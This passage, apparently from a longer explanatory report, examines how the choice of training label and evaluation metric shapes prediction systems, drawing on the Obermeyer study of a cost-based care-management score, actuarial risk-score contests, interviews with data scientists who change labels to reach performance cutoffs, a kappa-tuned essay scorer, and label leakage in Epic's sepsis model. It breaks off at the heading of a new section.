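To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on a random two-thirds of the data, again without race. One predicted total cost, and another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted health, measured as the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

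They tested all three models on the held-out third. For each model, they took the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk and calculated these patients' share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions.

| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
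| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the models had similar predictive performance. On any one outcome, the best and worst models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points, but the share of Black patients in the top group ranges from 14.1% to 26.7% across the models. All three labels would have been defensible, and a developer looking only at overall accuracy would have had little warning of how much the choice of label affected that share.

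The top group chosen by the model trained on chronic conditions had 41% more of those conditions than the cost model's top group, so calling the two models "similar" slightly overstates their likeness. The difference matters if the aim is to reach the sickest patients. But the chronic-conditions model's top group accounted for about a quarter less of total costs. A hospital that chose between the models by how well they predicted cost would therefore have bought the one that was worse at finding sick people.

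The results for avoidable costs weaken the case for total cost as the practical choice. On that measure, the health model did almost as well as the total-cost model (18.2% compared with 18.7%), and the model trained on avoidable cost did clearly better than both.

The commercial score was trained on national data, and its top group was 17.7% Black. The top group under the new cost model, which was fitted to this hospital's own patients, was 14.1% Black. The comparison is rough because the second figure covers only the held-out third, but it fits the idea that tailoring a model more closely to local costs can make the selection more unequal.

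*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three labels using AEq, a measure based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Black and white patients in the high-risk group differed by 0.47 on AEq when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was active chronic conditions.

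The number of active chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. A condition is recorded only if somebody diagnoses it, and it counts as active only if the patient seeks care for it. People who struggle to see a doctor will therefore have fewer recorded conditions than they really have, just as they have lower medical bills. As a training label, the count is probably much closer to need than cost is, but it may still underestimate the need of these same patients. It therefore helps to test a score against several proxies with different weaknesses, including laboratory results.

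### How much the doctors corrected

People often defend such scores by saying that they only advise, as Wisconsin's supreme court held about COMPAS. Doctors at this hospital did influence who got many of the places. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients the programme actually enrolled, who made up 1.3% of the sample, with those it would have enrolled under four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

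| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

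Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black. The actual group was 19.2% Black, and the difference was not statistically significant. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, which is about the most these figures can support.

The hospital could have chosen patients better without changing the score. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health from among patients with similar scores, 26.9% of the places would have gone to Black patients, and the programme would have reached almost twice as many active chronic conditions. Enrolment depended partly on factors other than doctors' decisions, such as the practice's location and whether a patient lived in a nursing home. But doctors had each patient's records, and enrolment within each band of scores was still close to random.

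### The case for cost, and what it leaves out

Health is hard to measure with one number. Obermeyer says in the Commonwealth Fund interview that no data set contains a variable called "get sick", only scattered signs such as blood pressure, kidney function and hospital stays. Cost is a single figure that insurers already record carefully for every member, and it tends to rise with illness among both Black and white patients. The programmes also exist partly to save money, so it makes some sense to start with the patients who will be most expensive.

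In *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer*, Williams (2024) raised the cynical version of this argument, that health plans cared about cost all along and got the score they wanted. Obermeyer replied that predicting cost is a poor way even to save money. The score identifies people who already have good access to care, but an insurer could save more by finding people who cost little now because they are untreated and who will later need dialysis or an amputation. This fits the evidence that care management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A label based on total cost therefore combines spending the programme should reduce with spending it should increase.

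Replacing cost with a good measure of illness would not necessarily identify the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Suppose one patient will spend 20 days in hospital next year whatever the nurses do, while another will spend 8 days there without the programme and 3 days with it. A health system that ranked them by a perfect prediction of need would give the place to the first patient and prevent no hospital days, when giving it to the second would prevent five. Health systems that rank patients by need assume that those with the greatest need will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues state this assumption openly, and their new labels also depend on it.

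Predicting benefit is harder, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the programme. Developers would need outcomes for comparable patients inside and outside it, ideally after random assignment. Ordinary records are a poor substitute, since the old score has already influenced who was enrolled. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of decision systems. Developers mostly benchmark them on predictive accuracy, but accurate systems sometimes fail to improve anyone's health, education or job prospects. The paper suggests that rules based on how each person would respond to an intervention may be preferable to rules based on risk.

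### An industry contest judged by cost

Optum was one of many companies that used cost. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, had published comparisons of risk scores in 1996, 2002 and 2007. The next comparison, *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016), tested 42 models from ten vendors on a sample of one million insured people. Models of the kind used for care programmes predicted 2013 costs from 2012 claims.

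The best-known measure in the comparison was R-squared, the share of the variation in cost that a model explains. The fullest version of Impact Pro tested reached 20.7%, and the best model, from the consulting firm Milliman, reached 24.8%. Hileman and Steele warned against relying on R-squared alone and added several other measures, but these also measured how well the models predicted cost. One was the AUC for finding the top 1% of spenders, a task they linked to care management.

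Some vendors already offered predictions closer to the aim of a care programme. Impact Pro, for example, could calculate a patient's probability of being admitted to hospital. Hileman and Steele evaluated only the traditional risk score, so improving these other predictions did not raise a vendor's place in the ranking.

Hileman and Steele did check subgroups in their comparison. They divided each group's average score by its average actual cost, and cited a suggestion that a result within 10% of a perfect match is reasonably accurate. They grouped people by illness, age and sex, level of spending, generosity of insurance and region, but not by race. Adding race would probably not have exposed the problem. In the hospital data, Black and white patients with the same score differed in cost by only about 3% at the median and 4% at the top, so the score would very likely have passed.

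Hileman and Steele had a good reason to focus on cost. They mainly had in mind risk adjustment, which moves money from insurers with healthy members to insurers with expensive ones. For that purpose, insurers want to know cost itself, so no proxy is involved. Hileman and Steele also advised buyers to choose measures that match their problem. The problem arose when health systems took a score well suited to these transfers and used it to decide which patients should get a nurse.

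Vendors still used the comparison in their marketing. Milliman (2016) announced that its software "tops the competition", and SCIO Health Analytics (2016) advertised that it had been included. The experiment with three labels suggests that a main score trained on chronic conditions would have ranked lower, but it is unknown whether any vendor gave up a better label for that reason.

### What happened after the study

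Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their study. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The two sides then tried a remedy together. They kept the sample, the inputs and the training procedure, and changed only the label, from future cost to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The company had the records and the staff to build a much less biased version without a new algorithm, so the lock-in was not technical, at least in its case.

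Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. That is true, but this hospital gave its doctors such data, and enrolment still hardly differed from a random draw among patients with similar scores. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Obermeyer told Williams that the company's technical staff had been glad to fix the problem, but that its response later "took a turn for the worse", which he attributed to its lawyers and risk managers.

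Obermeyer also worked with other insurers that used similar tools. He told the Commonwealth Fund that every cost-predicting algorithm they used turned out to be biased, and that changing the label worked there too, or could be expected to. Most of the organisations did not have a list of the algorithms they were using, and nobody was in charge of them, so a biased score can stay in use for years without anyone deciding to keep it.

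Some vendors and regulators have since added checks. Milliman (2020) began examining its own models for racial bias with two meant for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* reported that the federal agency that runs Medicare told private Medicare plans in early 2024 to make sure, before using a tool, that it does not perpetuate or worsen bias.

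Whether such checks help depends on what they compare. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) presents a model that predicts acute care visits and cost for patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The researchers checked both predictions for racial bias. For cost, they compared predicted with observed values in each racial group. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have done well on that test, because it predicted cost accurately for Black and white patients alike.

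In June 2026, Obermeyer returned to discuss the industry's progress on *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF. It is still unclear from public sources which label Impact Pro uses.

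## How data scientists change what they predict to reach a score

Developers who are unhappy with a score can change the label as well as the model. A team that cannot predict one outcome well may switch to one that is easier to predict. Its reported score will then rise, whether or not the system serves its purpose any better.

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) found that the choice of label can change results considerably more than the choice among nearly optimal models trained on the same label. The hospital experiment with three labels fits this finding, since models of similar accuracy selected very different groups of patients.

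For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, to learn how teams choose a label. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand, and it fits how the interviewees worked. They started from the data they had, tried a label, looked at the result and tried again. They seldom defined a concept first and then collected data to measure it.

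### Five criteria and a fixed cutoff

The interviewees weighed five criteria when judging a label.

| Criterion | Question | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the label measure the intended concept? | A long stay in an emergency department may reflect short staffing and not severe illness |
| Predictive performance | How well do predictions match the recorded outcomes? | One data scientist went ahead with a project only if the AUC reached 0.7 |
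| Simplicity | Can the team explain and maintain it? | Colleagues distrusted a model that combined several signs of student engagement, so the analyst used a single outcome |
| Resource requirements | What does it take to build and run? | A maths tutoring company made do with few test scores because more tests would take up lesson time |
| Portability | Will it work in other places? | A veterinary team used coarse health information so that the model could run in different clinics |

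The interviewees did not apply these criteria equally strictly. They often accepted a less valid label if it made the system simpler or cheaper, particularly when they thought little was at stake, but several had hard cutoffs for predictive performance. Guerdan and colleagues think this is probably because performance can be summarized in a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

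A cutoff is sensible while the label stays fixed, since it stops a team from releasing a model that hardly predicts anything. If the team can also change the label, the cutoff favours outcomes that are easy to predict. Suppose a label close to the aim gives an AUC of 0.68 and one further from it gives 0.74. Each AUC measures agreement with its own label, so the higher figure shows only that the second outcome is easier to predict, not that the model serves the aim better.

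### From the heart to the kidneys

One data scientist who was interviewed was building a model to predict health complications in people with diabetes. The first label, a cardiovascular outcome, proved hard to predict. The data scientist switched to a measure of kidney function because it was strongly related to the biomarkers in the data.

The label was so closely related to the inputs that it was unclear whether the new model had found a real predictive signal. For example, the label might be whether a patient's kidney filtration rate will be below 60 at the next check, and the inputs might include today's rate. A patient whose rate is 45 today will probably still be below 60 next time, so the model can score well by more or less repeating a laboratory result that the doctor already has.

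The data scientist knew about this weakness and accepted it because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method. They said they would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic. That is reasonable, but people can keep using a label after the project it was chosen for has ended. Another interviewee, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether students' college grades would average above 3.0, because other teams had done so.

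### An essay scorer that never gave full marks

The director of a data science team at a large education company described a tool that marks essays from 1 to 6. The team began with the most prominent measure in the field, quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the tool's marks with human ones. But "the model simply never gave that top score", and some students would rewrite an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a 6.

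The formula suggests how this can happen. If $t_i$ is the tool's mark for essay $i$, $h_i$ the teacher's mark and $n$ the number of essays, then

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_i (t_i-h_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j (t_i-h_j)^2}$$

The numerator in the formula for kappa is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of marks. The denominator is the sum expected if the tool's marks were assigned to the essays at random. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out that a tool that gives every essay the same mark has a kappa of 0, so choosing middling marks to be safe does not always raise the score. A tool can still raise its kappa by avoiding only the top mark.

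In a hypothetical set of 100 essays, the tool ranks ten above the rest but cannot distinguish between them. Teachers give three of those ten a 6, four a 5 and three a 4. The tool's mark differs from the teachers' by one for 32 of the other 90 essays and matches for the rest. The tool and the teachers both give these 90 essays 20 twos, 35 threes, 25 fours and 10 fives.

| Mark for all ten strongest essays | Sum of squared differences | Sum expected by chance | Kappa |
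|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | 215.5 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 48 | 256.5 | 0.81 |

Developers who select by kappa will choose the version that gives fives, and the three essays that earned a 6 will not get one. In general, raising a group of essays from 5 to 6 improves kappa only if the teachers' average mark for that group is above

$$5.5-(1-\kappa)(5.5-\bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the teachers' average for all essays and $\kappa$ is the value before the change. In the example this threshold is 5.14, and the ten essays average 5.0. If the training loss is squared error, the threshold is 5.5. A model that is unsure which essays are outstanding may never reach either threshold.

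Other essay scorers have similar problems. In *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), the most accurate model did poorly at assigning the marks 1, 2, 5 and 6, and a language model also did poorly at the extremes. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) still calls quadratic weighted kappa the standard metric, but notes that its fixed squared penalty may not reflect the marking scheme.

The director eventually adopted a different measure, which balanced accuracy with some chance of a perfect score. The label was still human marks, so only the criterion changed. Guerdan and colleagues describe the change as part of developing the tool, although the remark about rewriting suggests that the director also knew how students behave once they have such a tool.

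The team could replace the criterion early because the flaw was visible in the tool's output. Anyone who looks through a few hundred marks on a six-point scale will notice that there are no sixes, while a list of patients ranked by predicted cost has no such obvious gap. The team also needed no new records, because it could run a different calculation on the marks it already had. In the diabetes project, the label was changed to suit the score, whereas here the team gave up some agreement on the standard measure to get a tool that students would accept.

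### A good score that did not save a project

A third data scientist wanted to flag patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages the gut. The first model predicted test results with good accuracy, but the data scientist then realized that doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill.

Suppose a clinic wants a model to find patients whose coeliac disease its doctors have missed. The clinic has 10,000 patients, and the doctors have tested 400 of them for the disease, mostly people with stomach pain or unexplained weight loss. A model trained on those 400 learns to tell coeliac disease from other illnesses with similar symptoms. The held-out cases used to score it come from the same 400, so a high score doesn't show how well the model works on the other 9,600, who include the patients it was built to find.

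*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) discusses this kind of gap more generally. Decisions often determine which outcomes people can observe. For example, courts can observe new arrests only among defendants they have released.

The team considered several workarounds, found none feasible and stopped, even though the project had strong support. The data scientist had found the flaw by comparing the people in the data with the people who would come to the clinic. Looking at the score would not have revealed it. They were trained in machine learning and only later learned of case-control methods, techniques from medical statistics that would have suited the problem. The project might have continued if the team had included a statistician.

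### How a good customer became a credit score

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a project as it happened, so their account depends less on what people remember than interviews do. One of them worked for six months in 2017 on the data science team of a large American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary sold car dealers leads, which were the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

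Staff first agreed to define a lead's quality as whether a particular dealer would finance the person, which made past dealer decisions the natural label. But few dealers shared those decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. It had scores for about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges that differed from one supplier to another. Market research indicated that a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan, so the team reduced the label to whether a score was above or below 500.

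Even this label was hard to predict. Many people had scores between 476 and 525, on both sides of the line, and the best accuracy was only slightly better than a coin toss. Free tax data by postcode did not help, and the team would have had to buy commercial data to find out whether it did. Two months later the company halted the project. One business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling different kinds of low credit score apart. By then the analyst was judging the project by its latest label rather than by its original aim of keeping dealers happy.

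Missing data, not the poor score, caused the changes of label in this project. The poor score then helped to end the project. The case is therefore good evidence that teams redefine a problem to fit the data they have, but weaker evidence that they do so to reach a cutoff.

The redefinition could have affected borrowers. With dealer decisions as the label, the company would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to lend to them. With a credit score cutoff of 500, people below it might never have reached a dealer. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the first version was fairer. If dealers' past decisions were biased, using credit scores might have sent dealers customers they would otherwise have overlooked. The team did not explicitly debate these consequences.

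### In defence of making do

Passi and Barocas hold that every translation of a business goal into a prediction task is imperfect, and neither they nor Guerdan and colleagues set out to blame data scientists. Guerdan and colleagues even argue that improvisation can produce solutions nobody would have planned. They compare a rule that teams must finalize the label before training to "blindfolding the bricoleur".

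The best example comes from a learning platform whose team wanted to know whether simpler texts helped weak readers. The team had proper reading scores from only a small fraction of schools. A data scientist found that pupils' behaviour in an early lesson predicted those scores reasonably well, and used that behaviour as a substitute at the other schools. This team also changed its label for practical reasons, but it checked the new label against the reading scores where it had them. The diabetes project, as described, had no comparable check.

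Another interviewee estimated students' "work ethic" from the gap between their school grades and the grades that their test scores would predict. Students with low estimates were more willing to copy homework, and the estimates matched later graduation rates. But working evenings or being ill could also lower a student's grades below what their test scores suggest and make graduation less likely, so the match only partly supports calling the gap "work ethic".

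Guerdan and colleagues also see a danger they call standard erosion. In several projects, interviewees had relaxed their standards for validity to improve performance or simplicity. The researchers suggest that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they start. Teams could then still change the label, but would find it harder to overlook what they had given up.

### How common are such changes?

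Fifteen interviews can show that data scientists make these changes and how they do it, but not how often. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks, and many of the quoted examples come from very experienced people. The diabetes, essay and coeliac cases and the 0.7 cutoff each rest on one person's account. Practice may differ in finance or social media, where data are more plentiful or the rules are different.

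Published scores give indirect evidence on a much larger scale. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers. They found more values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer just below, than in the smooth spread expected if researchers simply reported what they found. These thresholds have no scientific basis, but researchers use them. For example, *Leveraging multigenerational health data to enhance mental disorder risk prediction*, published in 2025, counts an AUC from 0.70 as acceptable, though it notes that the scale is not universally standardized.

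White and colleagues list twelve ways to raise an AUC above a threshold, including changing the outcome and using inputs that are proxies for it, much as the kidney biomarkers were. The pile-ups of AUCs just above thresholds do not show which method anyone used. Journals may also prefer higher values, although the pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impact or novelty.

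No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted changes of label directly. This would require a record of the label each team first intended to use, and such records are rare. White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published?*, found 928 prediction-model studies in a large public registry and estimated that only 27% lead to a publication within ten years. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* noted in 2025 that researchers still have no duty to register such studies. In 2026, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* found no protocols or registrations for the 36 studies it reviewed.

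Changes to outcomes can be counted in clinical trials, where registration is common. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (2026) compared the first and latest registrations of 150 trials and found that only 10.6% of the outcomes in the latest versions were unchanged. Many of the changes only added detail, and trials differ too much from prediction models for the figure to apply to both.

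An experiment could avoid the need for old records. Guerdan and colleagues gave most of their healthcare interviewees five possible labels for how urgently emergency patients needed care, and asked which were better. They then showed the interviewees how well models predicted each label and asked again. Researchers could repeat this with a few hundred participants and count how many change their choice after seeing the scores.

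## Sepsis alerts: a good score earned after doctors had acted

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, and *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* puts deaths worldwide at about 21.4 million in 2021. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves a patient's chances. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality.

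Doctors often recognise sepsis late, because its first signs, such as a fast pulse or shortness of breath, also occur in many other illnesses and no single test confirms it. Hospitals therefore use software that scans medical records and alerts staff to patients who may be developing it. Even a correct alert changes little if a doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

### How Epic built its model

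The Epic Sepsis Model is part of Epic Systems' health record software. Epic Systems serves 54% of US patients, according to a company statement cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 to 20 minutes. Hospitals choose the score that sets off an alert, and Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8.

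Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from the records of 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The records came from three health systems, and Epic used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the developers studied hundreds of variables and kept 50, including laboratory results, vital signs, earlier hospital visits and medication orders.

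The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic labeled patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Both choices were convenient because hospitals keep billing codes for every patient and the software records the time of every order. But Andrew Wong, who led the first large outside test of the model, told MedCity News (*Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021) that the resulting model was trained to find "which patients will be billed for sepsis".

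### From a doctor's suspicion to a high score

Suppose a patient arrives at noon with a cough and a slight fever. At 2:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture to look for bacteria and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. At 2:45 the doctor orders antibiotics. The patient recovers, and the hospital bills for sepsis.

The training data labels this patient as having sepsis, with onset at the time of one of the doctor's orders. The training algorithm gives large weights to whatever tends to be in the record around that time. A lactate result is much stronger evidence than a slight fever, because many patients have a slight fever, while doctors order lactate tests mainly for patients who worry them. The model can therefore match the label well by learning when doctors are worried.

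Suppose another patient has sepsis and nobody notices. The record contains no lactate test and no antibiotics, so the score stays low. If no doctor makes the diagnosis, the hospital will not bill for sepsis, and the training data will label the patient as not having it. A high score for this patient would then increase the model's loss, even though the alert is meant to identify patients like this one.

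Researchers call the first of these problems label leakage, meaning that information about the outcome gets into the inputs. Whether it inflates the quality criterion depends on which scores the tester counts. A patient may have hundreds of scores during a stay, and testers commonly reduce them to the highest one. If $s_i(u)$ is the score of patient $i$ at time $u$, and $T_i$ is the time at which the tester stops counting, then

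$$S_i=\max_{u<T_i}\ s_i(u)$$

The AUC then compares $S_i$ between patients with and without sepsis. The choice of $T_i$ is part of the criterion and can matter more than anything else about the model.

In a hypothetical group of nine patients, a model gives each patient 1 to 9 points for vital signs and adds 20 once a doctor orders antibiotics. Patient H, who has a chest infection but not sepsis, also gets antibiotics.

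| Patient | Sepsis? | Highest score before any order | Highest score over the whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 8 | 28 |
| B | yes | 6 | 26 |
| C | yes | 4 | 24 |
| D | yes | 2 | 22 |
| E | no | 9 | 9 |
| F | no | 7 | 7 |
| G | no | 5 | 5 |
| H | no | 3 | 23 |
| I | no | 1 | 1 |

Over the whole stay, the model ranks 19 of the 20 pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.95. Before any order is placed, it ranks only 10 correctly, an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. With an alert threshold of 20, four of its five alerts are for patients with sepsis, but all five come after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. A rival model that ignores orders might rank 14 pairs correctly in both periods, an AUC of 0.70. Developers who select by the whole-stay AUC would reject the rival, although only it could give a doctor new information.

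### The first large outside test

Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. They replaced Epic's label with clinical definitions close to those of two federal health agencies, and counted only scores from before sepsis began. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

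At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The rest, nearly four in five, had received them under ordinary care. The 183 make up 7% of all the patients with sepsis, although MedCity News reported the figure as 7% of those whom clinicians had missed. The hospital would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find each of the 183.

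Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Epic's better point was that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients in real use. That is a substantial number for one hospital in less than a year, but the benefit depends on staff continuing to respond to the other alerts. One doctor told a podcast about a patient with lung disease whose breathlessness and fast heart rate set off sepsis warnings two or three times a day.

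Singh said the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, not that Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The test changed both definitions and the hospital, so nobody can tell from it how much each change contributed to the lower AUC.

Epic also pointed to more favourable results from Colorado. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) tested the model on 8,206 stays, using diagnosis codes as the label. Its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals already used. But the model reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test. Bennett and colleagues, who included an Epic employee, acknowledged that the hospitals' existing programme might already have identified some of these patients.

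### Stopping the clock at the first order

The 2021 test stopped counting scores when patients met a definition of sepsis, and doctors often act before then. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The researchers therefore calculated the model's performance with three stopping points.

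| Scores counted | AUC | Patients with sepsis whom the model flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first order, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest stopping point, flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as patients picked at random. Among the orders, blood cultures mattered most. The AUC was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they used fluids as the stopping point. They suspect that the model's inputs, which include antibiotics, reflect what clinicians already believe about a patient.

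Leakage does not explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Prediction is also harder early in a stay, when less is known about the patient and the illness may hardly show. To separate these causes, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out everything doctors ordered. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that fall of 0.09 reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier, more than half of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 may have the same cause.

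Taking each patient's highest score probably exaggerates the contrast as well. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others. They therefore had about three times as many scores over the whole stay, which would raise the AUC even if the scores were random. With an early stopping point, patients without sepsis probably have more scores, since half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission. This could be why the AUC of 0.47 is slightly below chance.

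A later stopping point is also reasonable, because a doctor who orders a lactate test may still be unsure, and an alert could then prompt them to start antibiotics sooner. When Kamran and colleagues ignored the tests and stopped at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is above chance but far below the 0.87 for the whole stay.

### A new label and a retrained model

Epic responded to the 2024 study by saying that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and found that it benefited patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*. The Michigan researchers had tested the older version, and by then Epic had a replacement. Epic began developing the replacement in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis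 algorithm*.

The second version, released in 2022, uses a different label, Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with signs of failing organs. Epic said this definition did not exist when it built the first model. The new model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients.

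Wong and Yasir Tarabichi, who had published a favourable trial of Epic's alerts in 2021, then tested the second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The second version also did better than the first on the same patients at every site, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted.

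Dutta and colleagues ran the second version in another health system, with the scores hidden from staff, and compared three definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 visits. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition used in federal quality reporting and 0.85 for one used in public health surveillance. They also cite a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in one emergency department, where the AUC was 0.90 for the second version and 0.77 for the first.

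These figures are a real improvement, but they are not directly comparable with the 0.62 from Michigan, which came from patients admitted to hospital. In 68% of the visits studied by Dutta and colleagues, the patient went home from the emergency department. Most of these patients had a very low risk of sepsis, so they supplied many pairs that were easy to rank, as people unlikely to reoffend do in a ranking of defendants. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

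The results before treatment also depend on which order is used as the cutoff. Dutta and colleagues found no drop for Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. When the cutoff was the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75. A separate measure of precision rose, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed, so the fall in AUC is hard to interpret.

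False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues found that, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients at the four sites they studied had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

The new label still depends on what doctors do. In the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats is therefore counted as not having sepsis, as under the billing label. Alerts were live during the study and could have prompted some of these orders, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think this effect is unlikely to be large, because sepsis rates did not change and the old version had already been sending alerts.

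Sepsis-3 may also set the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, a survey from the University of Pennsylvania, asked 153 clinicians when they would have started antibiotics in eight real cases.

On average, the clinicians in this survey would have wanted to begin treatment seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert two hours before onset would count as early by the label, but it would come about five hours after the time they chose.

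In August 2025, about three years after the new version came out, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 still used the original.

### Where alerts have helped

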